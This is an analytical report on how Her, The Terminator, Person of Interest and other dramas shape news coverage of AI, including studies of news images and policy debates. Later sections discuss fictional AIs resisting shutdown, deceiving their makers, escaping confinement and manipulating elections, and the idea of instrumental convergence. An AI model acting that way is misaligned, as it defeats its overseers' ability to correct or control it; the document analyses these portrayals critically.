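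Some senators saw no reason to hurry. Todd Young said the incident did not justify departing from the plan he had drawn up with the Senate's majority leader, and John Fetterman offered his own voice for ChatGPT.

The senators NOTUS asked about the dispute talked about imitation, elections and labelling AI output, all present-day concerns. None mentioned attachment to a machine, the subject of the film. *Her* had helped make a voice famous, and the voice then drew political attention to a different risk from the one in the film.

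The bill predated the dispute. The senators had released a discussion draft in 2023, and the dispute later provided a famous victim to use in explaining it. When Coons and Blackburn introduced an updated version in July 2024, a headline republished by RightsTech, *Senators want to prevent the next Scarlett Johansson AI voice fiasco* (2024), presented it as a response to her case. But JD Supra's *Is NO FAKES the Answer* doubted that the bill would have helped her. It covered computer-generated replicas of a person, so Johansson would have had no claim under it if OpenAI had used another actress's natural voice.

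The sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025, this time with OpenAI among its supporters, according to The Hollywood Reporter. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office reported in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, more than two years after the "teachable moment", Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

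### Companion chatbots and Character.AI

Emotional attachment to AI became a political subject through products that had little to do with OpenAI's demonstration. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI let users design a character's personality and choose their relationship with it, including a romantic one. By 2024 Character.AI had more than 20 million visits a month. On Janitor AI, another companion site, users started 2.1 million conversations with Valentine's Day bots within days in February 2025, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT*.

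Families sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the deaths of users who were minors. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The bankruptcy raised the question of who owns users' conversations, which Theodore never worries about in *Her*. TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale would include user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

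It is hard to credit *Her* with any of this attention, because the deaths of teenagers, the lawsuits and the failure of a company once worth a billion dollars would have been news without the film. The film did give writers a quick way to explain how someone could love a chatbot.

The film was also a poor guide to what users would complain about. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) began with nearly 1.4 million posts from Reddit communities about AI companions, dating from March 2017 to August 2025. They kept only the 3,383 in which a filter found strong signs that the writer was describing their own romantic or sexual use of an AI, then sorted these into topics with software and checked the topics by hand. Over the years, the discussion moved from happy accounts of intimacy towards platform rules, technical faults and effects on the rest of users' lives. The direction of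 this change is clear enough, although such a strict filter must have missed many relationships that people described in other words, and Reddit users are not typical of everyone.

In *Her*, Samantha leaves because she has outgrown people, whereas the AI partners discussed on Reddit are more likely to change because a company has updated the model. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of one Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that coping with updates and loss was one of six main themes.

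### How often writers reach for the film

There appears to be no count of how many news stories about AI companions mention *Her*, but individual examples are easy to find. Every's *Artificial Intimacy* (2022), about Replika users who believed their companions had come to life, opened with the film two months before ChatGPT was released, so writers were citing it before Altman's post. The introduction to *My Boyfriend is AI* begins "Her is here!" In April 2026, Religion Unplugged's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is* opened with Theodore before turning to real teenagers. In a 2025 Center for Democracy and Technology survey of high school students, roughly 20% said that they had had a romance with an AI or knew someone who had.

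A search for articles that mention *Her* can't show how common the comparison is in coverage of AI companions, because it leaves out the stories that don't mention the film. A content analysis would take a sample of all stories about AI companions and count the references. It could also record whether the writer used the film as a warning, a joke or a compliment to the engineers. Without such an analysis, it is fair to call the comparison a familiar opening, but not to say that it dominates the coverage.

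### A shared example or a product ideal

Writers have found the film useful for explaining attachment to AI. Religion Unplugged, for instance, uses Samantha's love for hundreds of others at once to ask what a relationship with an AI amounts to. Readers who have seen the film already know that a person's feelings for an AI can be sincere even when the relationship is a bad one, a point that would otherwise take some time to explain.

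But the example of *Her* leads writers to discuss the couple and forget the company selling the AI. Tech Policy Press' *Five things the movie Her got wrong and a bit right* points out that the film never shows a chief executive making decisions about the product. Quartz's *The movie 'Her' imagined perfect AI companions. We built manipulative ones instead* argues that the business model rules out a real Samantha. The company's absence from the film also bothered WNYC's critic, and most of the trouble at Character.AI concerns the company's role.

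The other reading is that *Her* made the risk attractive. The main evidence is that Altman named the film as his favourite, twice asked its star to voice his product, and advertised the result with the film's title. The Conversation's *ChatGPT and the movie Her are just the latest example* also sees the film's influence in OpenAI's promotional videos, where the chatbot encourages a nervous job candidate much as a girlfriend might. A columnist in The Star's *AI’s ‘Her’ era has arrived* (2024) considers Samantha an odd model for a chatbot, given how the story ends. Flick Filosopher's *why Scarlett Johansson is considered (by some) an ideal AI voice* describes the film as gentle horror and says Altman misunderstood it.

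Altman may not have misread *Her*. Siegler mocked the idea that the ending teaches a lesson about AI, and argued that it has more to do with Jonze apologising to his former wife, the director Sofia Coppola. Altman's enthusiasm also looks less eccentric beside the 2014 reviews, since critics at Paste and Grantland admired a film in which the technology was not the villain. The film's warning is mild enough that audiences can easily take it as encouragement.

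The claim that *Her* served as a product ideal is better documented than most claims about a film's influence, because the person it influenced said so in public. But it explains only how one company chose to present a voice in 2024, not why people become attached to chatbots. People were already doing that in the 1960s with ELIZA, a program that could only exchange typed text. Jonze got the idea for the film in the early 2000s from an article about a chatbot, and remembered that talking to it had been exciting for about 20 seconds.

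## The Terminator in news coverage of AI

Writers often use *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a computer tries to exterminate humanity, to explain the danger of AI, much as they use *Her* to explain love for a machine. The film is too old to have caused any recent peak in attention, but coverage prompted by other events uses its images and language. AI researchers have complained for years that these images are everywhere and that they mislead the public. Counts of newspaper images give only limited support to the first claim, and people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about the second.

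### What the films supply

James Cameron made *The Terminator* for $6.4 million, and it earned more than 12 times as much, according to *The Terminator at 40* (Watts, 2024). Most of the film is a chase. A cyborg assassin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, arrives from the future to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the man who will lead the human resistance. Skynet, the military AI network that sent the assassin, has started a nuclear war, but the audience only hears about this from another character.

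In the backstory given in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the American government puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence. Skynet learns very fast and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

News pictures rarely show Skynet, which has no body to photograph. They show the films' robots, which are metal skeletons that can pass as human when covered in skin. Software has no visible form, so a picture editor with a story about a language model has the same problem Cameron had with Skynet, and a robot is a quick solution.

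The Terminator-style robot is also the easiest picture to find. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher explains that most journalists use stock photographs, and that stock libraries offer little apart from blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code. The researcher adds that these pictures have barely changed in decades, although the technology has. Editors also have a commercial motive. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times told a parliamentary committee that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. She was talking about words, but pictures probably work the same way.

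### How often newspapers print robots

The belief that Terminator pictures dominate news coverage of AI rests largely on people's memories. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, said in 2017 that the picture on press articles used to be "always Terminator, 100 percent", though he was seeing less of it by then, according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. Sam Altman complained in December 2023 that every article about OpenAI in its early days had used the same Terminator photo, according to Reason's *The Terminator*. Both men ran AI organisations that would have preferred other pictures.

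Better Images of AI, a non-profit that campaigns against clichéd pictures of the technology, invites people to search online for "AI images" and notice the pattern in the results. The search is a fair test of what image suppliers offer, but it can't show which images newspapers print.

*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examined the images in AI coverage from six German quality titles (the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Die Welt, Die Tageszeitung, Der Spiegel and Die Zeit). The sample included every illustrated print article with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its headline or subtitle from 2019 and from the year beginning in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three coders recorded what the 818 images showed. An image could count more than once, for instance if it showed both a person and a robot.

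| | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrated articles | 125 | 464 |
| Images | 150 | 668 |
| Objects in the images | 219 | 1,009 |
| People, share of objects | 44% | 45% |
| Computers, share of objects | 9% | 13% |
| Robots, share of objects | 16% | 7% |
| Robots, number | about 35 | 67 |
| Robots per 100 images | about 23 | 10 |
| Humanoid share of the robots | 80% | 97% |

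People were by far the largest group in both periods, and were usually the subjects of the article, such as scientists, managers and musicians. Robots fell to less than half their earlier share, and computers overtook them. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT changed how journalists imagined AI, from a human-like machine to a program for everyday use. It also gave picture editors something to show. ChatGPT made up 19% of the computer objects in the later period, the same share as computer chips.

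The 7% figure understates how often readers saw robots, because it is a share of objects rather than images. If no image contained more than one of the 67 robots, one image in ten showed a robot. The same calculation for 2019 gives nearly one in four. The six titles printed more than four times as many AI images in the later period, so the number of robots almost doubled even as their share fell, and a regular reader probably saw more of them than before.

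The people in these photographs were not there to represent AI. Objects meant to depict the technology itself made up 37% of the total in 2019 and 23% after ChatGPT. Robots were more than two-fifths of those objects in 2019 and roughly three in ten after ChatGPT. Robots did not dominate these newspapers' pictures overall, but a humanoid robot remained a common choice when an editor wanted to show AI itself.

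Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the pictures suited the articles. Robots appeared most often with articles about reinforcement learning, a method common in robotics in which a system learns by trial and reward. They also served as a general symbol of AI when an article named no particular kind. Only 8% of the later articles on generative AI had a robot picture. The researchers conclude that there was no striking mismatch between pictures and text. This is a little generous, since reinforcement learning has also produced programs without bodies, such as those that play the board game Go.

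### Why other counts differ

An earlier study came to a different result. In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) analysed news images from AItopics, a website that collects articles about AI. They used an image-recognition model, rather than hand coding, to group similar-looking images into ten clusters, then interpreted what each cluster had in common. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, the study found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019.

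Several differences between the studies could explain this. The images studied by Zhai and colleagues all date from before ChatGPT, when the German newspapers also used more pictures of robots. A website that gathers AI stories from many places will include technology news from outlets that rely on stock images, whereas a national newspaper can send a photographer to take pictures of the people in its stories. The images were also counted differently. Software that sorts images by appearance will tend to group humanoid robots together, but it may split photographs of people into several groups by setting. The German coders counted all people in a single category.

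A smaller comparison by Kong, which Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also describe, suggests how both results could be right. People appeared in 72% of the AI images Kong examined from The New York Times and 85% of those from China Daily, but when an image showed an application of AI, it was typically a humanoid robot.

These studies count robots in general rather than Terminators specifically. LeCun recalled that Terminator pictures had become less common by 2017, while Zhai and colleagues found robots becoming more common up to 2019. Both could be true if editors had replaced the film still with stock images of shiny white robots. No count settles whether they did, so the complaint that newspapers keep printing the metal skeleton from the film still depends on examples.

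Fiction takes up little of the text in news coverage of AI. In *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) analysed 4,968 German articles about AI from national, regional and specialist outlets, published from 2018 to 2021. They used software to sort the text into 25 topics based on which words tended to occur together. AI in novels, films and television made up 4.2% of the coverage. A separate topic on the distant future, which included superintelligence and had "Hawking" among its distinctive words, made up another 2.7%. Trade fairs, universities and company news each received more space than either topic.

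This does not contradict the image counts, because Kieslich and colleagues did not study images, and a report on university funding can appear under a picture of a robot. They found that coverage of AI in the arts rose when an important new book or film about AI came out, so releases did serve as news pegs. But the large swings in total coverage had other causes. Coverage peaked in early 2019 after the German government published its AI strategy, collapsed when the pandemic began, and recovered in 2021 around the time of the European Union's proposed AI Act.

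### A test of tone is not a test of pictures

Researchers in digital health call the belief that negative coverage, especially imagery from the film, is to blame for public concern about AI "Terminator Syndrome". They worried that this belief was discouraging scientists from talking to journalists and the public. To test the belief, they ran Google's sentiment-analysis software, which scores how positive or negative a text is, on news about AI from 1956 to 2018. They found no support for the claim that the coverage was negative. Fast and Horvitz had found the same for The New York Times.

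The result is good evidence against general press hostility to AI but very little evidence about the Terminator, because the software scored only words. An article praising a program that detects tumours would count as positive even if its photograph showed a metal skull with red eyes. Earlier research on news framing, which Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues review, suggests that when a picture and a text conflict, the picture often prevails. An average over six decades would also hide a minority of very frightening articles among many dull, favourable ones about new products.

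The tone of coverage has also changed since 2018. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study, covers 1,682 headlines about AI from ten European and American newspapers in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The number of headlines rose from 273 to 1,409, negative sentiment rose by 59%, and positive sentiment fell by 26%. The study's "AI anxiety" index, built from features of the wording, is meant to capture headlines that present AI as an alien force acting independently of people. The index rose by 61% in the five regional papers but fell by 7% in the five national ones.

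The German image study covered only national quality newspapers, so the gap between regional and national papers is a reason to treat its results with caution. If national quality papers cover AI more soberly than others do, the decline in robot pictures may not have happened elsewhere. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues warn against applying their results to other outlets or countries.

### The complaint reaches Parliament

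In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, published *AI in the UK* after taking evidence on how the public sees the technology. Many researchers and other witnesses involved in AI development said that the public had an unduly negative view of AI, largely because of Hollywood and sensational reporting. Some feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops in the 1990s and 2000s. They also thought that talk of superintelligence distracted from more immediate problems.

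Others thought that AI's developers shared the blame. Two witnesses argued that scientists exaggerated AI's abilities in order to win research grants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter complained of "utter puff" in the media, but said researchers were ultimately responsible for clarity and asked why they were not working with journalists to get better stories published.

The committee agreed only partly with the complaint. It called media coverage extensive and important, but occasionally sensationalist, and said the government should neither intervene in reporting nor try to promote an entirely positive view of AI. In the UK Government's reply that June, *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), ministers nevertheless spoke of working towards "a more constructive narrative around AI", which seems close to what some of the industry's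 witnesses had wanted.

Lord Holmes, who took part in the inquiry, later told the Lords that of all the lines the committee had offered the press about the report, journalists wanted the one about killer robots destroying humanity. He was speaking in a debate on AI weapons, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*.

In December 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*, a review of AI stories, with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They asked why Western stories mostly feature hyper-aggressive machines like the Terminator, while Japanese fiction more often presents a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. The contrast shows that storytellers don't have to make intelligent machines killers. The two organisations also objected to a lack of diversity and to the sexualised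 robots of films such as *Ex Machina*, so their criticism went beyond frightening stories.

Better Images of AI has since tried to change the images editors can choose from. In 2023, it published a guide with the Leverhulme Centre to picturing AI without the clichés. Part of its argument is that a picture of a robot acting alone leaves out the people who build, sell and use the system, which makes it harder to see whom to hold accountable.

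### Does the comparison mislead?

The release of *Terminator: Dark Fate* in autumn 2019 brought a good deal of publicity to AI researchers' criticism of the series. The BBC used the release as an occasion to interview researchers, and BBC News' *Why Terminator* reports what they disliked about the films.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that the Terminator films did not fit the current understanding of how people build AI systems, and that the best systems of the day could not control the body of a mouse. He thought people should worry more about how humans abuse AI, such as in surveillance and warfare. Edward Grefenstette, a researcher at Facebook, said the uncontrollable, all-powerful AI of the films was "not going to happen". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson said that AI was already helping to destroy democracies. But she and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge University saw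 some value in a film that made people think about future weapons.

A film about loss of control led to a BBC article that drew attention to present-day harms instead. Its writer also noted that news outlets had often used *Terminator* stills to illustrate stories about minor advances, and ended by asking whether readers would have clicked on this article without its photo of a killer robot.

Some of the researchers' objections are now out of date. In 2019 it was reasonable to point out that AI systems could play Go or recognise faces and do little else, but the limits of those systems did not settle how risky AI could become. Bengio later led the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition treats loss of control as a risk serious enough to define and assess.

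In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI will not want to take over, however intelligent it becomes. They wrote that the urge to dominate others comes from a survival instinct that animals evolved, and that AI lacks this instinct because it never had to evolve as animals did. They also thought that stories of machine domination distract people from likelier risks.

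Many people who fear losing control of AI also dislike comparisons to *The Terminator*, but for a different reason. In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on a podcast and asked Kelsey Piper, who reports on AI risk, whether that danger was real. She answered that the real risk does not look much like *Terminator*, and that stories of robots who come to hate humanity and turn up with guns had damaged serious work by making it seem ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI risk, had complained in 2018 that journalists insisted on putting a Terminator on every article. He said nobody on his side of the debate expected computers to spontaneously turn malicious.

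*AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022) is the best-known reply, written by a pseudonymous blogger who admits to having no relevant expertise. It reduces the worry to two claims, that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. These claims make a rogue AI plausible in a film and lead some researchers to expect a catastrophe in reality.

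The post's strongest evidence is the films' dialogue, which shows that Skynet does not hate anyone. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back because its operators are trying to switch it off. This is close to what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will share some intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off, because a system can't achieve its goal once it is off. skluug suspects that critics are confusing Skynet with the machines of *The Matrix*, one of which compares humanity to a plague. The confusion is common, and even Watts, an academic who studies the film's influence, writes that today's military drones "don't hate us as Skynet does".

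Instrumental convergence is also the standard answer to LeCun and Zador. An AI could resist being switched off without an evolved instinct, as long as it had a goal and understood that being switched off would keep it from achieving that goal. Their argument works well against a machine that craves power for its own sake, but the characters don't describe Skynet that way.

skluug concedes several differences. Time travel is absurd. The war between people and machines is far too evenly matched for one side to be superintelligent, presumably because there would otherwise be no film, so the real danger might be better described as worse than *Terminator*. Some researchers also expect failures of other kinds. The news site Vox had run an article by Dylan Matthews on two scenarios from the researcher Paul Christiano, under a headline promising that an AI disaster would be creepier than the film.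 But Matthews took the AIs' search for influence in the second scenario to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence of every kind, including control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

About a month after the post, Yglesias took its side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He thinks the two camps are talking about different parts of the film. A listener who pictures an android in a leather jacket firing a shotgun will think anyone who compares AI risk to *The Terminator* is an idiot. Yglesias thinks the useful comparison is with Skynet, whose decision to start a war happens off screen. He also likes the third film, in which blowing up one company turns out to have only delayed Skynet, because rival armies still have reasons to build such systems. That is a fair picture of the political difficulty, and critics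 of the comparison seldom mention it.

His other argument, that worried AI researchers should embrace the films if complacent ones find them annoying, is weaker. People can be annoyed by a comparison because it is wrong. He also cites a BBC article as a sign that mass culture creates fear of AI, but the researchers quoted in it believed this and did not measure it.

The distinction between Skynet and the android also explains why newspaper pictures are harder to defend than the verbal comparison. A writer can mention Skynet and add that the time travel and shotguns are irrelevant, but a picture editor can only print the android's skeleton, the part of the film that even skluug and Yglesias want readers to forget. Readers who see it may conclude that the danger lies in robot bodies and that there is nothing to fear until such robots exist.

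Whether the comparison is wise also depends on the audience. Readers of skluug's post pointed out that the comparison might attract some people and put off others, probably including machine-learning engineers and policy staff, whose help matters a good deal. But skluug has a point about honesty, because denying any resemblance and then describing machines that kill everyone is likely to confuse people or make them suspicious.

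There is less reason to think that the comparison leads governments to act. skluug mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's account of two 1998 asteroid films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which drew wide attention while asteroid tracking was gaining political support. But in Ord's account, astronomers had first watched a comet hit Jupiter, which could have prompted both the films and the support, and he was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. *The Terminator* had been famous for nearly 40 years when skluug wrote the post, and skluug still complained that hardly anyone was working on the problem. If a well-known film were enough to produce action on AI, it should have done so long before.

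### Autonomous weapons and politicians

The comparison is most natural in debates about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. According to Watts, in 2016 the American general Paul Selva called the legal and ethical problems of these weapons a "Terminator conundrum". Curtin, in *Apocalypse Delayed*, quotes Watts and his colleague Ingvild Bode, who call references to the franchise "ubiquitous" in this field. Curtin also quotes a 2024 article in the magazine Jacobin about footage that Israel released of the death of one of its main enemies. A YouTube viewer commented that the footage was like a scene from the film.

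But real weapons that look like the film's machines can pose a different danger. Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author, wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons but does not expect them to rebel. He fears that they will follow orders too well, and that large numbers of cheap armed drones will let a small group kill on a vast scale. That is a risk of malicious use, which a film about a disobedient machine does little to explain. The small drones that crash into their targets in Ukraine raise another question, which Watts and Bode have studied, about how much control the operator really has.

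References to the film can also mislead the people who buy the weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* argues that American defence officials use popular culture to explain what AI means for war, and that imagining a world of Terminators may hide AI's more ordinary uses, such as processing data and supporting decisions. These uses are easy to overlook because, like most software, they are hard to photograph.

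The film's makers have encouraged the comparison with real events. Cameron has called "the weaponisation of AI" the biggest danger. Schwarzenegger said in 2023 that Cameron had predicted the future and that machines becoming self-aware and taking over was now a reality. Elon Musk has kept referring to the films since his 2014 remark about *The Terminator*.

Politicians and officials have more often mentioned the films to reassure people. On 29 August 2019, the anniversary of the day Skynet becomes self-aware, the US Government Accountability Office wrote in a blog post that AI was still a long way from Judgment Day. Paul Scully, then Britain's technology minister, told a London conference in 2023 that people who talked only about a "rogue, Terminator-style scenario" would miss out on the good that AI can do. The Independent reported that in a Lords debate on an AI bill, the Conservative peer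 Lord Ranger recalled HAL 9000 and the "ultimate hellish future" of Skynet as fears that Hollywood had planted in his generation. He wanted developers to have room to innovate. Scully and Ranger both used the film as a reason to worry less about loss-of-control risk, as Piper had feared.

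## Television dramas from Person of Interest to Pantheon

A television drama can keep the same viewers for much longer than a film can. The 103 episodes of *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) last about 74 hours, compared with less than two for *Ex Machina*, so the series' writers had time to explain how an AI works and how it might go wrong. But there is little evidence that series have raised public concern about AI, and most of it consists of ratings, reviews and interviews with the people who made the shows.

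### Person of Interest and the Snowden leaks

Jonathan Nolan, a co-writer of *The Dark Knight*, created *Person of Interest* for the American broadcast network CBS. Its main character, Harold Finch, is a reclusive programmer who built a system called the Machine for the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Machine searches phone calls, emails and camera footage for signs of terrorism. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government ignores, so Finch hires a former CIA officer to prevent them.

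The series began as a story about mass surveillance, a present-day harm. Nolan took ideas from Shane Harris's book *The Watchers* and from former intelligence and technology workers, according to Time's *The Real Government Data-Mining Program Behind the Machine on Person of Interest*. Some observers at first called the premise far-fetched, the Associated Press (2014) reported. In June 2013, between the second and third seasons, Edward Snowden revealed the surveillance programmes of the National Security Agency (NSA), including PRISM, which collected messages from internet companies. The writers had invented a young NSA whistleblower 16 months before they heard of Snowden, according to Truthdig's *This TV Show Predicted NSA Surveillance*.

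Journalists used the series to talk about the leaks. The New Republic's *NSA Surveillance on TV* included it among dramas that had anticipated PRISM. Smithsonian magazine interviewed Nolan and fellow producer Greg Plageman for *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* before they spoke at a symposium on surveillance that October. The leaks made the series topical, much as OpenAI's voice demonstration later did for *Her*.

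There is little sign that *Person of Interest* had prepared the public to object to surveillance. It had just finished a season as the fifth most watched show in the United States, yet Nolan called the public's response to Snowden "slightly underwhelming". Plageman thought that people loved their phones and Wi-Fi too much to stay outraged.

Viewers may not have come away opposed to surveillance, since the Machine's data helps save somebody nearly every week. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Is Making Political Science Fiction* objected that the series made the NSA's programme look highly effective, which it does not seem to have been. Nolan denied that he was defending PRISM, but he told Smithsonian magazine that the series assumes such a system could be good in the right hands.

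### Boxing and training the Machine

AI researchers speak of "boxing" a system when they restrict its contact with the outside world. Finch's Machine gives its users only a social security number, and they must work out whether its holder is the likely killer or victim. Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that officials with fuller access could use the system to eliminate political rivals or sort citizens by their opinions. He compared the system to Gmail, whose users let software read their messages because they trust that no human will.

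This limit protects people from the Machine's owners but does little to restrain the Machine, which in the second season secretly arranges its own move to an unknown location so that nobody can interfere with it.

The Person of Interest episode "Prophets", which 9.4 million people watched on 21 October 2014, shows in flashback how Finch trained his AI, the Machine. The first version adds code to itself and falsely tells Finch that he wrote it, so he shuts it down. The next hacks his partner's computer and ignores Finch's attempts to reprogram it, so he has to unplug it. When Finch refuses to let a third version out, it sets a server on fire to try to kill him by removing the oxygen from the room.

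The Machine deceives its maker, Finch, resists changes and tries to escape, as instrumental convergence would predict. Finch decides he has to teach it to care about people. The episode distinguishes restricting what an AI can do from shaping what it wants, a distinction that gets little attention in *Ex Machina*.

Samaritan, a rival AI introduced in the third season, lacks the restrictions that Finch built into the Machine, and its operators can direct it at chosen targets. In the episode "Prophets", it rigs the election for governor of New York and has the winner killed so that her deputy takes office. Samaritan's human ally, a former British spy called Greer, willingly takes its orders because he has decided that humans make terrible rulers. At the end of the fourth season, Samaritan carries out what Greer calls a "correction", removing people it considers a problem.

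In io9's *Forget Skynet*, from early 2015, Nolan said he liked to ask what would follow if an AI had already taken over. He thought people would hardly notice one that quietly manipulated markets and politics. Plageman said they had created one moral AI and one that might have no morals, since nobody knew whether a real AI would have them. This version of loss of control has no robot army, and some of the humans involved want it to happen.

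The writers also considered whether a safe AI would stay safe if somebody had to rebuild it. By the end of the fourth season, what is left of the Machine fits in a briefcase. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015), Nolan said the next season would explore whether it would still be the same Machine when Finch's team turned it back on.

### Why the series turned to superintelligence

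Nolan has said that the series was always about AI. In io9's *Person Of Interest’s Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, published after the third season ended in May 2014, he recalled someone asking early on whether viewers needed to know that there was a machine. Plageman insisted that they did. But in *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, Maass quotes Plageman giving another reason for the emphasis on AI. After Snowden, he said, nobody asked anymore whether the surveillance was science fiction, so the series needed a new question.

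The timing of the episodes supports Nolan's account, because the season in which the Machine moves itself ended a month before the leaks. But news seems to have changed how soon he expected such machines. In October 2013 he told Smithsonian magazine that a computer as smart as a human was still a long way off. Seven months later he expected a roughly human-like intelligence within five to ten years, perhaps before the series ended. Google had bought DeepMind in between, and when Maass interviewed Plageman that summer, Plageman urged people to look the company up.

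Nolan also consulted Musk and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025). Like *Ex Machina*, the series drew on people already thinking about advanced AI.

Plageman's warning was as strong as any from the scientists. He compared the race to build AI to the Manhattan Project and called AI "the next great existential risk". But he was speaking to a digital-rights researcher for io9, a science fiction site, and a television producer was unlikely to make the headlines that Hawking did. When Nolan discussed the series in early 2015, he cited Hawking's and Musk's warnings as background. By then, the series was probably gaining more from the debate about AI than it contributed.

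| Season | Dates | Viewers at premiere | Viewers at finale | The AI story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sept 2011–May 2012 | 13.3 million | 13.5 million | The Machine supplies numbers |
| 2 | Sept 2012–May 2013 | 14.3 million | 13.2 million | The Machine moves itself |
| 3 | Sept 2013–May 2014 | 12.4 million | 11.0 million | Samaritan appears |
| 4 | Sept 2014–May 2015 | 10.6 million | 8.2 million | Samaritan hunts the Machine |
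| 5 | May–June 2016 | 7.4 million | 6.5 million | The two AIs fight to the end |

Critics preferred the later seasons of *Person of Interest*. On Rotten Tomatoes, the first season has an approval rating of 63% and every other season has 100%, although none of these scores is based on more than 14 reviews. Meanwhile, the series lost half its audience, and the seasons that dealt most with superintelligence had the fewest viewers. The AI plot may not have caused the decline, since CBS moved the series to a later slot on a different night for the third season and held back the fifth until May 2016.

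*Person of Interest* has drawn renewed attention with the AI boom. Nolan told Semafor in 2025 that people talked to him about the series more than almost anything else he had made.

### Humans and Westworld

*Humans*, which Channel 4 and the American network AMC adapted from a Swedish drama, ran for 24 episodes from June 2015 to July 2018. A family buys a "synth", an android servant, and the elder daughter fears that such machines will make her education useless. Some of the synths turn out to be conscious. The series is more about lost jobs and the treatment of machines that can suffer than about machines escaping control. Its first episode drew 5.5 million live viewers in Britain and 1.7 million in the United States, and the British audience fell to 4.0 million by the end of the first series.

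*Humans* began a month before Tegmark's institute published its second open letter, but that letter was about autonomous weapons, which have little to do with the show's household servants. Apart from the ratings, the only evidence of how people responded to *Humans* is critics' impressions. Most reviewers liked it, but that doesn't show whether it entered public debate.

Nolan and his wife, Lisa Joy, created *Westworld*, which ran on HBO from 2016 to 2022. In the show, visitors to a Western theme park rape and murder lifelike robots called hosts, who gradually become conscious and rebel. HBO said the first season averaged about 12 million viewers an episode across all its platforms.

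The best evidence of *Westworld*'s influence concerns people who build AI. Nolan held the premiere in San Francisco, and Sam Altman was among the guests. In the story, the park's android hosts get subtle new habits called "reveries", linked to memories that the staff thought they had erased. Recovering those memories starts the hosts toward consciousness. Nolan told Semafor that some people at AI labs were basing ideas about machine memory on the reveries, and that he didn't know whether to feel alarmed or flattered.

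He named no lab, and he has a stake in the claim. Engineers also have ordinary reasons to want a chatbot that remembers its users. If he is right, technologists found something to copy in *Westworld*, as they did in *Her*, even though both stories end badly. In a 2024 interview, Nolan said he was less afraid of the robot played by Evan Rachel Wood than of people misusing AI or being misled by it.

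### Black Mirror as a figure of speech

Charlie Brooker's *Black Mirror* began on Channel 4 in December 2011 and later moved to Netflix. Each episode tells a new story, so the series doesn't focus on a single risk, and some episodes have nothing to do with AI. In "Be Right Back" (2013), a woman buys a program built from her dead partner's digital traces and finds that it cannot replace him, which anticipates the later worry about AI companions. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* lists 31 million views for the seventh season, compared with 145 million for *Adolescence*, the most-watched series of those six months.

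People commonly call a disturbing product or policy "very *Black Mirror*". *Pantheon*'s writers adapted the title to describe the tone of their own series as "Rainbow Mirror", according to Freethink's *Pantheon creator Craig Silverstein on uploading our brains to the internet*.

Calling something "Black Mirror" conveys unease without identifying the danger. The expression could refer to surveillance, a copied mind or just a creepy advertisement, whereas "Skynet" at least refers to a machine that its operators cannot switch off. The popularity of "Black Mirror" as an expression shows that people know what the series is like, but not that watching it made them more worried. To test that, researchers would have to account for the possibility that people who already distrust technology are more likely to watch.

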